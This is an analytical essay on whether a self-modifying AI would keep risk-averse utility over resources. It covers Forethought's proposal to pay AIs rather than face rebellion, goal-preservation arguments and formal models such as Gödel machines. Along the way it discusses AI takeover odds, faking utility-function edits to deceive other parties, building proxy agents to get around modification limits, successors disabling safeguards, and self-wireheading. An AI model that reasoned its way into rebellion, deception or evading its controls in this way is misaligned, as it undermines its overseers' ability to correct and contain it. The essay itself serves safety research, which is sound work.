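# Would a self-modifying agent keep its diminishing returns to resources?

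## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

An agent has diminishing returns to resources when each extra unit adds less to what it values than the unit before. Economists have long used this idea to help explain why people buy insurance and turn down fair bets. More recently, AI safety researchers have taken it up, because an AI with this trait might accept a small, reliable payment when an AI without it would gamble on seizing far more. But a capable enough AI might be able to rewrite its own program and remove the trait.

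A simple choice shows how diminishing returns can affect an agent's decisions. An agent can take $40 for sure or flip a coin that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. (The example comes from *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report by Forethought, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI.) An agent that values every dollar equally flips the coin, because half of 100 is 50, which is more than 40. A second agent values a total of w dollars at u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w). For this agent, $40 is worth 1 − e^(−0.4), or 0.330, while $100 is worth 0.632, so a half chance of $100 is worth 0.316. The second agent therefore takes the $40, but it would flip the coin if the sure sum were $37.

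Suppose this more cautious agent can edit its own source code to replace the formula with one under which all dollars count alike. One argument is that it would not make the change, because it would judge the edit by its current formula, and by that formula becoming an agent that flips the coin is a loss. Another is that an agent that thought hard about its values might come to regard its preference for the $40 as arbitrary or mistaken, and revise it. A trait is *reflectively stable* if an agent that has it, understands it and could remove it would choose to keep it. The question is whether diminishing returns to resources are reflectively stable, and for which agents.

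### Utility functions and their shapes

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In expected utility theory, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality.

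Doubling every utility, or adding seven to all of them, changes none of the agent's choices. Utilities don't measure pleasure or effort. Saying that the step from $10 to $11 adds more utility than the step from $1,000 to $1,001 means only that the agent prefers an even gamble between $11 and $1,000 to an even gamble between $10 and $1,001. As Forethought points out, it doesn't follow that the agent works less hard for a dollar once it is rich.

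The question concerns the shape of the utility function when outcomes are amounts of resources. Utility is *linear* if each extra unit adds the same amount, so that the agent ranks gambles by expected amount alone. It is *concave* if each extra unit adds less than the one before. It is *bounded* if it can never exceed some ceiling, however much the agent gets. A concave function can be unbounded, like the square root, which keeps flattening but has no ceiling.

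| Utility of w dollars | Shape | $40 for sure | Half chance of $100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | linear, no ceiling | 40 | 50 | coin flip |
| √w | concave, no ceiling | 6.32 | 5 | $40 |
| 1 − e^(−0.01w) | concave, ceiling at 1 | 0.330 | 0.316 | $40 |

Only numbers within the same row can be compared. The two concave agents agree about this coin flip, but they can disagree when the prize is larger. The square-root agent gives up its sure $40 once the prize on heads exceeds $160, and for any sure sum, a large enough prize would make it take the gamble. The agent with the ceiling values a half chance of any prize at 0.5 at most, so no prize would make it give up a sure $70, which it values at slightly more than 0.5.

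The function in the last row belongs to the family u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), which economists call *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA. A larger α means a more cautious agent. "Constant" refers to the unusual property that a CARA agent makes the same choices between gambles whether it has one dollar or a million. If the agent has w dollars and gains x more, the exponential term becomes e^(−αw) × e^(−αx). The first factor depends only on existing wealth, so it is the same for every option and doesn't affect which one the agent prefers.

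In the literature, an agent is called "risk-averse" in dollars if, of two gambles with the same expected number of dollars, it prefers the one with less spread. An agent with concave utility in dollars behaves this way even if it has no dislike of risk itself, because it maximises expected utility rather than expected dollars. In some rival decision theories, an option's riskiness counts separately, and an agent built on one of those might have quite different reasons to edit itself.

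### What an agent wants, and what it wants resources for

The utility so far has been over dollars, but few agents would value dollars for their own sake. A *final goal* is something an agent values for its own sake. An agent's *derived utility over resources* is how much it values resources because of what they let it achieve for its final goals. This depends on how much the agent values each level of achievement and how much it can achieve with each quantity of resources, and either can make the derived utility function concave.

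Suppose an agent's only final goal is trees, and it values each additional tree equally. Good soil nearby soon runs out, so $40 pays for six trees and $100 for only ten. Offered $40 or a coin flip for $100 or nothing, the agent takes the $40, because a half chance of ten trees is worth only five. Then it discovers a way to plant trees anywhere for a dollar each, with unlimited land. The $40 would now pay for 40 trees, while the coin flip would pay for an expected 50, so the agent chooses the coin flip. Its final goal hasn't changed, but its derived utility has become linear in resources solely because it found a use for them that doesn't run out.

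Things go differently if the concavity sits in the final goal. Let the agent value t trees at 1 − e^(−0.01t). At a dollar a tree, it is a CARA agent in dollars with α = 0.01. If the price falls to ten cents, α rises to 0.1, so cheaper trees make it *more* cautious with money. And no invention can push its derived utility above the ceiling that its final goal sets. (It can still put a kink in the curve. If no trees will grow without a machine that costs $100, the agent flips the coin, because $40 buys nothing.)

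Beliefs about physics can matter as much as beliefs about prices. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon considered AIs that want copies of some genome, up to a limit of n copies. If n is so small that a trillionth of the universe is enough, the AI prefers a certain trillionth to a 10% chance of the whole. If n is about as many copies as the universe can hold, it prefers the 10% chance. If n is vastly larger than that, and the AI is certain of ordinary physics, its utility is linear in resources because it can never reach its limit. But if it sees a 10^(−20) chance that strange physics would allow 10^200 copies, that possibility outweighs everything else, and it puts its resources into physics experiments. Doubling the resources spent on experiments doesn't double the chance of a breakthrough, so the AI is fairly risk-averse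 even though its goal hasn't changed.

Forethought considers an AI that values only paperclips, values each equally, knows that a unit of resources always makes one more paperclip, and reliably picks the action it believes serves its values best. Such an AI has to be linear in resources. If training makes it risk-averse instead, then training must have changed its final values, its beliefs about what resources can do, or its basic rationality. Forethought conjectures that the final values are the likeliest to change, because an AI that was irrational or badly mistaken about resources would do poorly in the rest of its training. That seems reasonable, but it matters whether the conjecture is true, because an AI that was cautious only because of a mistaken belief would lose its caution on learning the truth.

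### Three ways for a choice to change

Suppose an agent that always took the $40 starts flipping the coin. There are three quite different things that might have happened.

It may have **new beliefs**. If the CARA agent learns that the coin comes up heads 60% of the time, the gamble is worth 0.379 to it, which is more than 0.330. The tree-planter is another example. Its derived utility over dollars changed shape because its knowledge of what dollars can do changed, though this looks like a change of values to anyone watching only the dollars.

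The agent may **behave differently under the same utility function** because its circumstances or methods have changed. The square-root agent takes the $40 when it has nothing. If it already has $1,000, it flips the coin, since √1,040 is 32.25 and the average of √1,100 and √1,000 is 32.39. (The CARA agent, as above, would make the same choice in both cases.) Employers sometimes produce a similar effect on purpose. Forethought gives the example of hedge funds, which design bonuses so that traders who are cautious with their own money take bolder bets with the fund's. Some self-modifications also work this way. An agent might write a rule into its own program, such as "accept all gambles of such-and-such a type", because it expects the rule to do well by its existing utility function.

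Or the agent may have **a new utility function**. The odds, its wealth and its knowledge are unchanged, but its program now contains w instead of 1 − e^(−0.01w).

We can distinguish a new utility function from new information or new circumstances by checking which option the old function favors given the agent's present information and circumstances. With a 60% coin, the old formula favors flipping. With a fair coin and a rewritten formula, the old one still favors the $40. The test is harder to apply to an agent that is unsure which utility function is right and treats this as something to learn, because for that agent a change of values can be a change of belief.

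These distinctions matter because the usual argument that agents will keep their goals, a tendency called goal-content integrity, concerns the utility function. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected almost all self-improving systems to protect their utility functions from modification. Even if that is right, an agent could still lose concavity that comes from soil prices or from uncertainty about physics. Conversely, a change in an agent's choices doesn't show that its values have changed, since a change in its circumstances or beliefs would be a more ordinary explanation.

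### Where the question came from

Practical interest in this question began with Shulman (2010), *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, which considered AIs that might plausibly defeat humanity but could not be confident of winning. Whether such an AI attacks depends on how the expected utility of cooperating compares with that of a fight it might lose. So if nobody can build robustly safe AIs, one fallback the paper proposes is to build AIs whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and to make credible commitments that leave them less to gain from winning.

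Salamon illustrated the idea with a toy problem. An AI in a box estimates that if it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down by humans. It can instead cooperate and collect a reward. If it is sure of getting the reward, it cooperates whenever the reward gives it more than 80% of the utility it would get from the universe. An agent whose utility is linear in resources would therefore need a reward of more than four fifths of the universe, while the CARA agent with α = 0.01 would need $161.

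Shulman, in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, argued that AIs would mostly be risk-averse about resources even if no one tried to make them so. Outside a narrow class of exceptions, he argued, very different utility functions lead to this risk aversion, and designers could strengthen the tendency. But this is a claim about derived utility, which depends on what AIs believe resources can do, and a more capable AI might learn more about that.

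Forethought revived the proposal in June 2026, with CARA as the recommended shape and actual wages as the reward. Its central calculation gives an AI with α = 0.01 a 50% chance of a successful rebellion. Success brings unlimited resources, which are worth 1, and failure leaves it with nothing. If it cooperates, it expects humans to keep their promise to pay x dollars with a probability of only 51%. It prefers to cooperate when

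0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

which rearranges to x > 100 × ln 51, or about $393.18. Round up and the offer is $394. This AI would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of everything. The $394 is a present value, and if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, it comes to a wage of about ten cents a day. The figure scales with 1/α, so an AI with α = 0.000001 would need about $3.9 million.

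The bargain is possible because the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win by rebelling. Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful AI might be too sure of winning for any offer to work. But the confidence needed to reject an offer can be very high. Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote the report, noted in the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* that a salary with a present value of $800 gives the example AI a utility of 0.9997, so it would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97%.

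All of these figures assume that the AI keeps its original utility function. If it changed that function from 1 − e^(−0.01w) to w, with the same probabilities, the price of its cooperation would rise from $394 to more than 98% of all resources. Past wages wouldn't lower this price, because the AI compares only what it can still get. It could collect its ten cents a day for years before making the edit. New beliefs could also raise the price if the AI's diminishing returns were only ever derived from its beliefs.

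Mallen (2026), in *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, raises a related worry about a similar proposal, that in some circumstances satisfying the AI's wants that take little to satisfy might leave it driven mainly by more ambitious ones. Forethought grants that preferring a chance of getting $394 to a nearly equal chance of getting the universe looks unwise to humans, but judges CARA preferences to be reflectively stable.

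## The argument that an agent will keep its goals

Forethought's judgment that CARA preferences are reflectively stable fits a more general argument, on which agents of nearly every kind would keep whatever goals they have. Omohundro made the argument in 2008, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated it under the heading of goal-content integrity. It goes roughly like this:

1. An agent that has a final goal, and can foresee what its actions will lead to, picks the action it expects to serve that goal best.
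2. Rewriting its own goals is one of the actions open to it. The main effect of a rewrite is on the agent's later choices, which will serve the new goal.
3. When the agent decides whether to go ahead, it still has only the old goal, so it judges the rewrite by that.
4. The old goal will usually fare worse in a future where the agent has stopped pursuing it.
5. So the agent will usually decline the rewrite, and will usually try to stop anyone else from making it.

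The standard illustration is about Gandhi. In the version in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016), someone offers Gandhi a pill that he knows would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he expects that taking it would lead him to kill, which he now considers terrible. The fact that he would later be content with his new values doesn't change his decision. He needs no special attachment to his own character to decide this way, as long as he cares whether people die.

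In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro (2009) stressed the importance of step 2. A faster algorithm helps an agent for the rest of its existence, so the agent has a strong reason to edit itself, but an edit that accidentally changes its goals does harm for just as long. He therefore expected self-improving systems to study themselves closely before changing anything, and to write out any goals that their designers had left implicit in the code.

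Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, because an agent will constantly replace its subgoals as it learns more. He thinks the tendency to keep final goals may be more fundamental than self-preservation. A program that can copy itself may accept the loss of any particular copy, so long as something with the same goals survives.

### What the argument implies about curvature

If the CARA agent with α = 0.01 has only one choice left, between the $40 and the coin flip, it declines to be rewritten as a linear agent. It can foresee that a linear successor would choose the coin flip, which the current agent values at 0.316, compared with 0.330 for the $40.

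A linear agent offered the opposite change, to become a CARA agent, also declines. If it stays linear, it will flip the coin and expect $50, whereas its CARA successor would accept $40 instead.

Either agent would accept the edit for a large enough payment. The CARA agent values the coin flip at about $37.99, so letting a linear successor choose it over the sure $40 costs the agent the equivalent of $2.01. If it faced no other choices, it would accept the edit for $2.02. The linear agent would want a little over $10 to accept the reverse edit. Larger gambles can raise the required payment enormously. If the coming choice is between a sure $400,000 and a half chance of $1 million, the linear successor will gamble. The CARA agent values that gamble at about $69, so it would want roughly $399,931 to agree to the edit. In general, how strongly an agent resists an edit depends on which choices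 it expects its successor to face and how bad the successor's decisions would be by the agent's current preferences.

An agent has no reason to resist an edit to its utility function if the old and new functions would lead to the same choices. When the stakes are a dollar or less, 1 − e^(−0.01w) is so close to a straight line that a CARA agent and a linear one will hardly ever choose differently. A CARA agent that expected only small stakes from then on would be close to indifferent about being made linear.

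Yudkowsky calls a trait of this sort a *reflectively consistent degree of freedom*. Such a trait can take several values, and an agent with any one of them wants, other things equal, to keep it. His leading example is the choice of utility function. Gandhi wants to stay Gandhi, and an AI that wants only paperclips wants to go on wanting them. He contrasts this with defects such as being bad at poker or failing to understand general relativity. We can expect a self-improving AI to fix those without anyone telling it to, because they interfere with nearly any goal it might have. A paperclip maximizer has no similar reason to change its utility function, because wanting paperclips doesn't interfere with anything it cares about.

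By this reasoning, an AI would keep the shape of its utility function just as it would keep a goal of making paperclips. This applies to the exact value of α as well as to whether the function is curved or straight. An AI with α = 0.01 would keep that value. If its developers aimed for 0.01 but training produced 0.000001, it would keep 0.000001, and the price of its cooperation in Forethought's example would stay at $3.9 million. The argument therefore supports persistence but doesn't favor either curve. Someone who hopes that a cautious AI will stay cautious can appeal to it, but has to accept that an AI whose utility function is linear after training won't become cautious through reflection.

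The CARA agent would not have to give up its concave utility function to become rational in Omohundro's sense. He expected self-improving agents to find and remove their own irrationalities, including ones that nobody was yet exploiting, and one might object that concavity is among them. But he meant something like preferring Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. An agent with those preferences can drive in circles, burning fuel, and end up no better off by its own standards. His remedy is to maximise the expected value of *some* utility function, which the CARA agent already does.

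### When an agent would rewrite its goals anyway

Step 4 includes the word "usually" because an agent can sometimes advance its old goal better by giving it up. Omohundro described three such cases, which all arise because an agent has to store its utility function somewhere, making the function part of the world. The agent can therefore care about the function itself, use resources to store it, or show it to others.

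In the first case, the utility function refers to itself. Omohundro's example is an agent whose utility is the total time for which the utility function stored inside it has the value zero. Such an agent should change the stored function. Omohundro thought this function was too odd for anyone to want to build, but Bostrom gives a more natural example, an agent with a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming someone motivated by compassion. Similarly, an agent that valued indifference to risk for its own sake would have a reason to make its utility linear in resources. People could plausibly have such goals, as could AIs that have picked up people's ideas about good character.

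In the second case, the agent may delete part of its utility function to save storage, if that part takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never affect a decision. This matters very little for curvature, since replacing 1 − e^(−0.01w) with w saves only a few characters. Even that saving could lead the agent that expects only small stakes to drop the curvature, because it expects to lose almost nothing by doing so.

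The third case, which Omohundro credits to Shulman, is commitment. An agent might add a taste for revenge to its utility function, even revenge that does it more harm than good, and then show the new function to a potential attacker. If the attacker believes the function is real, it may stay away, which leaves the agent better off by its *old* function. Bostrom calls the same idea social signaling, and gives the example of an agent that adopts keeping its word as a final goal so that others will do business with it. He also lists a related case, social preferences, in which others may want the agent to have certain goals, and it can change its own to please or spite them.

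(Bostrom remarks as well that people often seem happy to let their values drift. He suggests that this may be because they don't know precisely what their values are, which would make some of the drift a matter of finding out.)

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) build a theory on the third case in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They give three conditions that should account for most rewrites: the agent expects the rewrite to do better by its old utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly see its utility function. They open with a paperclip-maximizer that fears its programmers will switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe, and the programmers would know that. So it rewrites itself to care about their wishes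 as much as about paperclips, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than if they switched it off.

An AI that became by far the most powerful agent around wouldn't meet the conditions for such a rewrite, because it wouldn't need to care what others thought of it. Miller and colleagues expect it to keep its utility function. If instead many AIs of equal strength compete and a slight disadvantage is fatal, they expect each to give up almost everything it originally valued in exchange for a utility function that makes others treat it well.

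Some of this reasoning can lead a linear agent to adopt diminishing returns, and none of it favors linear utility in particular. Suppose a linear AI's developers can read its utility function, and would switch off a linear AI as too dangerous but keep a CARA one and pay it $394. The linear AI values $394 more than nothing, so it should make itself a CARA agent, provided it can't win a fight or deceive anyone. The general argument then applies to its new utility function, which it will want to keep.

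Miller and colleagues also discuss *Pascal's mugging*, in which someone with no credible power threatens an astronomically large harm unless the victim hands over some resources. If the victim's utility is unbounded, the mugger can always name a harm large enough to outweigh the tiny probability that the threat is real. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might change its utility function so that it would no longer gain by giving in. It could do this by bounding how much any outcome can matter, which gives an agent with linear utility a strategic reason to adopt a bounded utility function.

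### Rewriting oneself to bargain better

The clearest pressure towards linearity comes from bargaining. Suppose two agents have to divide one unit of resources, and if they can't agree they both get nothing. John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, which economists have used since 1950, is the division that makes the product of the two agents' utility gains as large as possible. If one agent's utility is the square root of its share x, and the other's is linear, the quantity to maximise is

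√x × (1 − x)

which peaks at x = 1/3. If both are linear, the quantity is x × (1 − x), and each gets half.

The square-root agent does badly because getting a little more raises its utility by a smaller proportion. At an even split, another 1% of the pie would raise the linear agent's utility by 2% and the square-root agent's by only about 1%, so giving the extra to the linear agent raises the product of their utilities. Loosely, the square-root agent has more to lose from a breakdown, relative to what it could gain by holding out.

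So the square-root agent has a reason to change its utility function. With a third of the pie, its utility is √(1/3), or about 0.577. If it visibly switched to a linear function, it would get half, which is worth √(1/2), or about 0.707, by its *present* function.

If two square-root agents meet, each has the same reason, whatever the other does:

| Share of an agent that... | ...if the other keeps √x | ...if the other is linear |
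|---|---|---|
| keeps √x | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| becomes linear | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Each agent does better by becoming linear, whatever the other does, so both give up their caution and each still gets the half it would have had if neither had changed its code. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied a game of this kind, in which the bargainers choose which concave utility functions to present.

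Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the general result in 1981. As Rausser and Simon restate it in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (2016), replacing a bargainer with a globally more risk-averse one always leaves the opponent better off. One agent is globally more risk-averse than another if every gamble that is unattractive to the second is even more unattractive to the first. The theorem holds for Nash's solution and for its best-known rival, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. So among CARA agents, a lower α is always an advantage in this sort of bargaining.

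But how much does a CARA agent care? Here is what one with α = 0.01 gets when it divides various sums with a linear opponent, by Nash's formula:

| Sum to divide | Share as a CARA agent | Share after becoming linear | Value of the two shares to the CARA agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $44.29 | $50 | 0.358 and 0.393 |
| $1,000 | $217.73 | $500 | 0.887 and 0.993 |
| $1,000,000 | $921 | $500,000 | 0.9999 and 1.0000 |

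In the last row, the agent gets only $921 from the bargain, less than a thousandth of the money. Editing itself would get it another $499,000 but add only 0.0001 to its utility, because $921 already takes it nearly to its ceiling. An agent like this has the most money to gain by editing itself, but almost no reason to do it.

The agent has to weigh what it gains from the edit against what its successor will do afterwards. The linear successor will accept gambles that the original would refuse, such as a coin flip that either slightly more than doubles its holdings or wipes them out. If someone offers that flip after the bargain, the square-root agent's sure half, worth 0.707, becomes an even chance of everything or nothing, worth 0.5. That is less than the 0.577 it could have had by leaving itself alone, so the edit is worth making only if the chance of such an offer is below about 63%. For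 the CARA agent dividing a million dollars, a chance of one in 5,000 is enough to rule the edit out.

An agent could try making itself linear only until the deal is done, but once linear it would decline to become concave again. The original would have to install a mechanism that forces the change, and Miller and colleagues point out that the successor would have every reason to look for it and disable it. They also worry about longer chains of rewrites. In one of their stories, a paperclip-maximizer and a thumbtack-maximizer agree to value both things equally, which suits them both. Then a powerful third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because the extra thumbtacks make the change worthwhile by their new function. The former paperclip-maximizer ends up hating paperclips, having approved each step by the goals it had at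 the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that the first rewrite include a condition against accepting any later one that does worse by the original function. An agent that made itself linear to win a bargain would need a similar condition if it wanted its old caution to influence later rewrites.

The rewrite also has to be visible and hard to fake. If the opponent can't see the agent's utility function, changing it achieves nothing. And if the agent can fake a change, faking is better, since the agent gets the larger share and keeps its caution. Miller and colleagues imagine a community of AIs that submit their code to a program that reports only their utility functions. Something like that would be needed for the bargaining motive to produce real rewrites rather than bluffs.

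Even then, the agent may not have to change itself. It could build a delegate with linear utility, authorize it to settle only this division, and collect half the resources afterward. Omohundro similarly thought that AIs could build proxy agents to get around attempts to stop them from modifying themselves. The delegate must be outside its maker's control while it bargains, or the opponent will ignore it and wait for the square-root agent to give in. But the maker keeps its own utility function, and it can limit what the delegate can gamble with later.

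Some edits would serve the agent better than straightening the whole curve. Rausser and Simon show that the link between risk aversion and weak bargaining is fragile, because it depends on how an agent values breakdown and other very bad outcomes. For any bargainer, they construct another that is tougher against every opponent but *more* risk-averse about all gambles that exclude those outcomes. For example, suppose an agent regards any share up to a quarter of the pie as no better than nothing, and values a larger share x at √(x − 1/4). Against a linear opponent it gets exactly half, the same as a linear agent would. It would then refuse to bet that half on double-or-nothing, because the half is worth 0.5 to it and the gamble 0.433. The square-root agent would do better to turn itself into this agent than into a linear one. Miller and colleagues mention a cruder edit of this type, in which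 an agent dividing $100 makes itself hate any share below 80%. It will probably get its $80, but if it meets another agent that has made the same edit, both get nothing.

Risk aversion can also help in some bargains. In the examples so far, the agreement is a sure thing and the only risk is that talks break down. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, considered agreements that might leave a party worse off than no agreement at all, such as a joint venture that could lose money. A more risk-averse partner then needs better terms before it will sign, and can get them. The economist Martin Osborne found something similar when he modeled bargaining as a war of attrition: a party may want to look more risk-averse than it is. So an agent that expected to bargain often would need to know what kind of bargaining it faced before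 it could tell whether to become more or less risk-averse.

### Whether dropping a goal breaks any rule

The discussion so far has assumed that an agent with a goal has a reason to keep it. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The argument for goal preservation is supposed to hold for any goal, so it can rely only on means-rationality. They contend that an agent never violates means-rationality by dropping its goal.

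In a slightly simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. On the first day she can press a button that will preserve her goal, and she knows that if she doesn't, she will wake up the next morning without it. She paints all day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer cares about the wall and does no painting. It is hard to say when she was irrational. On the first day she hadn't yet failed at her goal, and by the time she neglected the means to it, it was no longer her goal.

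This builds on a respectable view in philosophy. Someone is incoherent if she intends an end, believes that a certain means is necessary for it, and doesn't intend the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a "wide-scope" reading of this requirement, on which she can become coherent again by intending the means, giving up the belief, or dropping the end. If dropping the end is always a permitted way to restore coherence, it's hard to see how it could violate the requirement.

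Critics of the argument for goal preservation would say that Gandhi may well have a reason to refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, if he believes that killing is wrong. But the argument is meant to apply even to agents with no moral beliefs, so it can't rely on that reason.

The paper's claim is only that an AI that abandoned its goals would not be making an instrumental mistake. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Southan said that it doesn't predict that AIs will abandon their goals, and agreed that preserving a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

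A critic in the same discussion replied that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button. She wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she keeps the goal, yet she declines to keep it. She therefore fails to take a necessary means to a goal she still has. Southan and his co-authors had anticipated this reply. They answer that it isn't irrational to set oneself up to fail at a goal one won't have when the failure comes. The critic thinks this confuses failing to *achieve* an end with failing to take the means to it, and that only the second is irrational. That seems right. If Marian had locked away her only paintbrush on the first day, she would already have made a mistake that day.

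Decision theory also gives a more direct reply for the agents in this discussion, one that doesn't depend on the philosophy of intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* mostly sets decision theory aside, but notes that some people think it is the theory of instrumental rationality. In decision theory, an edit is an option like any other. The CARA agent rejects the edit because it has lower expected utility, just as it rejects the coin flip itself. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to examine agents whose desires are picked at random, and found a bias towards choices that preserve those desires. A bias allows exceptions, but Bostrom never claimed that agents would always preserve their goals.

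This reply assumes that the agent scores the whole future with its current utility function. It could instead score each moment with whatever function it will have at that moment. It would then want to install a function that is very easy to satisfy, and it would be adding up numbers from different utility functions, which have no common scale. Theorems about goal preservation also depend on which of these two ways the agent scores the future.

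Southan also suggested in the discussion that an agent might use its current goal to look ahead, but disregard failures that happen after the goal is gone. A CARA agent of this kind would not care about any dollars that its linear successor wins or loses. We can describe such an agent, but it values only the dollars it gets *while it is a CARA agent*, which is a different goal. It loses nothing by the edit because it already places no value on what happens afterward.

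The dispute is partly about which kind of agent someone would build. Southan allowed that AIs may well have self-preserving preferences, but observed that this would be a fact about those AIs and would not follow from instrumental rationality alone. The point has some force for an AI that developers have trained to be cautious by rewarding its choices between gambles. Such training could produce an AI that wants its future to contain a reliable $40, or one that habitually picks the safer option in front of it but has no view about what its successors pick. The second AI would turn down the coin flip every time, but it might not object if someone offered to make it linear.

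## Formal models of agents that can rewrite themselves

Two AIs that both turn down every risky coin flip could respond differently to an offer to make their utility linear in resources. Predicting their responses requires knowing how each evaluates edits to itself, as well as how it evaluates gambles. Several researchers have described agents mathematically in enough detail to prove what those agents would do.

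### Rewriting only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. One part of the program deals with the outside world and can start out as any ordinary learning algorithm. Another part searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the machine's utility function, and what the machine knows about its environment. Once the searcher finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

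If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching, so the value of leaving the code alone already includes any better rewrites it would find later. A proof that a rewrite beats leaving the code alone therefore also shows that it beats waiting for a better one. The proof also has to cover whatever the new code will do, including further rewrites. As long as the machine can foresee the later steps, this gives some protection against a paperclip-maximizer approving one sensible edit after another and ending up hating paperclips.

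A Gödel machine can rewrite its utility function like any other code, but only if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one. Suppose it has the CARA function with α = 0.01, and its only remaining choice is between the $40 and the coin flip for $100. A linear function would make it choose the coin flip, so to adopt one it would have to prove that the flip's expected utility under the CARA function, 0.316, is greater than the $40's, 0.330. It can't prove this if its axioms are consistent.

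The machine also passes up many edits that would help it, because some true statements have no proof from its axioms and it won't have time to find every proof that exists. So when the effects of becoming linear are too complicated to work out, it stays concave by default. Schmidhuber also describes a variant that makes any edit it can prove harmless. That machine might drop its curvature if it could prove that the curvature would never affect a choice.

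Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, considered an idealised agent that can calculate the expected utility of every option, so it doesn't need to search for proofs. At each step it uses its present utility function to choose both an action and the program it will run next. Hibbard proved that if such an agent changes its program only for a strict improvement, it will never change it. After any observation, the original program picks the best available action and successor by that same utility function, so no other program can do better from that point on. A strictly better program would have to do better after some observation, so none exists.

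Hibbard's proof assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, so it doesn't cover the bargaining cases, where an agent with square-root utility gains by switching to linear utility only because its opponent can see the change. A Gödel machine in such a case could make the switch if it could prove that the opponent would respond as expected.

The result also doesn't stop an agent from changing its beliefs. Hibbard points out that an agent can't use its present model of the world to judge whether a different model would predict better, so it has to compare the models with what it has already observed. The tree-planter could come to value dollars linearly through such a change in beliefs, without any edit to its utility function.

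### Three ways to evaluate an edit

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved a more general result in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and showed how it fails for agents that evaluate the future differently.

In their model, the agent and its environment take turns. At step t the agent picks an ordinary action, such as taking the $40, and the utility function u_(t+1) it will have at the next step. It can leave itself unchanged by picking the function it already has. The environment then returns an observation. Each utility function assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every possible history of actions and observations. The agent adds up these numbers over time, multiplying by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1, for each step of delay.

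Everitt and colleagues deliberately let the agent make any edit at any time, which is more than a real agent could do. If an agent with this much freedom keeps its goals, one with fewer options should keep them too. Ordinary learning doesn't count as an edit, because a policy specifies what to do after every possible history. An agent that starts flipping a coin once it learns that the coin favors heads is still following its original policy.

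Write h_t for the history up to and including step t. One type of agent, which the paper calls *hedonistic*, scores each step with the function it will have by then:

u_(t+1)(h_t) + γ u_(t+2)(h_(t+1)) + γ² u_(t+3)(h_(t+2)) + …

The other two types score every step with the function they have now:

u_t(h_t) + γ u_t(h_(t+1)) + γ² u_t(h_(t+2)) + …

The *ignorant* agent expects its current policy to keep choosing its actions no matter what edits it makes, while the *realistic* agent knows that after an edit, the new policy will choose them.

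Suppose a CARA agent with α = 0.01 and no money can decide once whether to replace its utility function with w/100. Afterwards it chooses between the $40 and the coin flip, and only its final wealth counts. (Since utilities in this model can't exceed 1, the linear function needs a maximum, which here is $100.)

| Agent | Expected score if it stays CARA | Expected score if it becomes linear | Decision |
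|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.330 | 0.5 | becomes linear |
| Ignorant | 0.330 | 0.330 | indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.330 | 0.316 | stays CARA |

The hedonistic agent becomes linear because it will then score the coin flip at 0.5. Its score would rise even if it still took the $40, which counts for 0.4 on the new scale. But the decision to edit depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. An agent with the function w/1,000 makes the same choices as one with w/100, but it scores the coin flip at only 0.05, so the hedonistic agent would rather stay as it is than adopt that function. It would switch to w/151 but not to w/152. A hedonistic agent that started with w/1,000 would turn itself into a CARA agent. So this agent rewrites its values, but it has no general tendency towards linear utility.

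If the hedonistic agent could install any function, it would choose one that assigns 1 to everything over either of these. By Theorem 14 of the paper, it can do no better. No step can score more than 1, so no plan can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and the constant function gives the agent that total whatever happens. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1. The program then has no reason to win at chess, and in the worst case its only goal is to survive and keep its perfect score.

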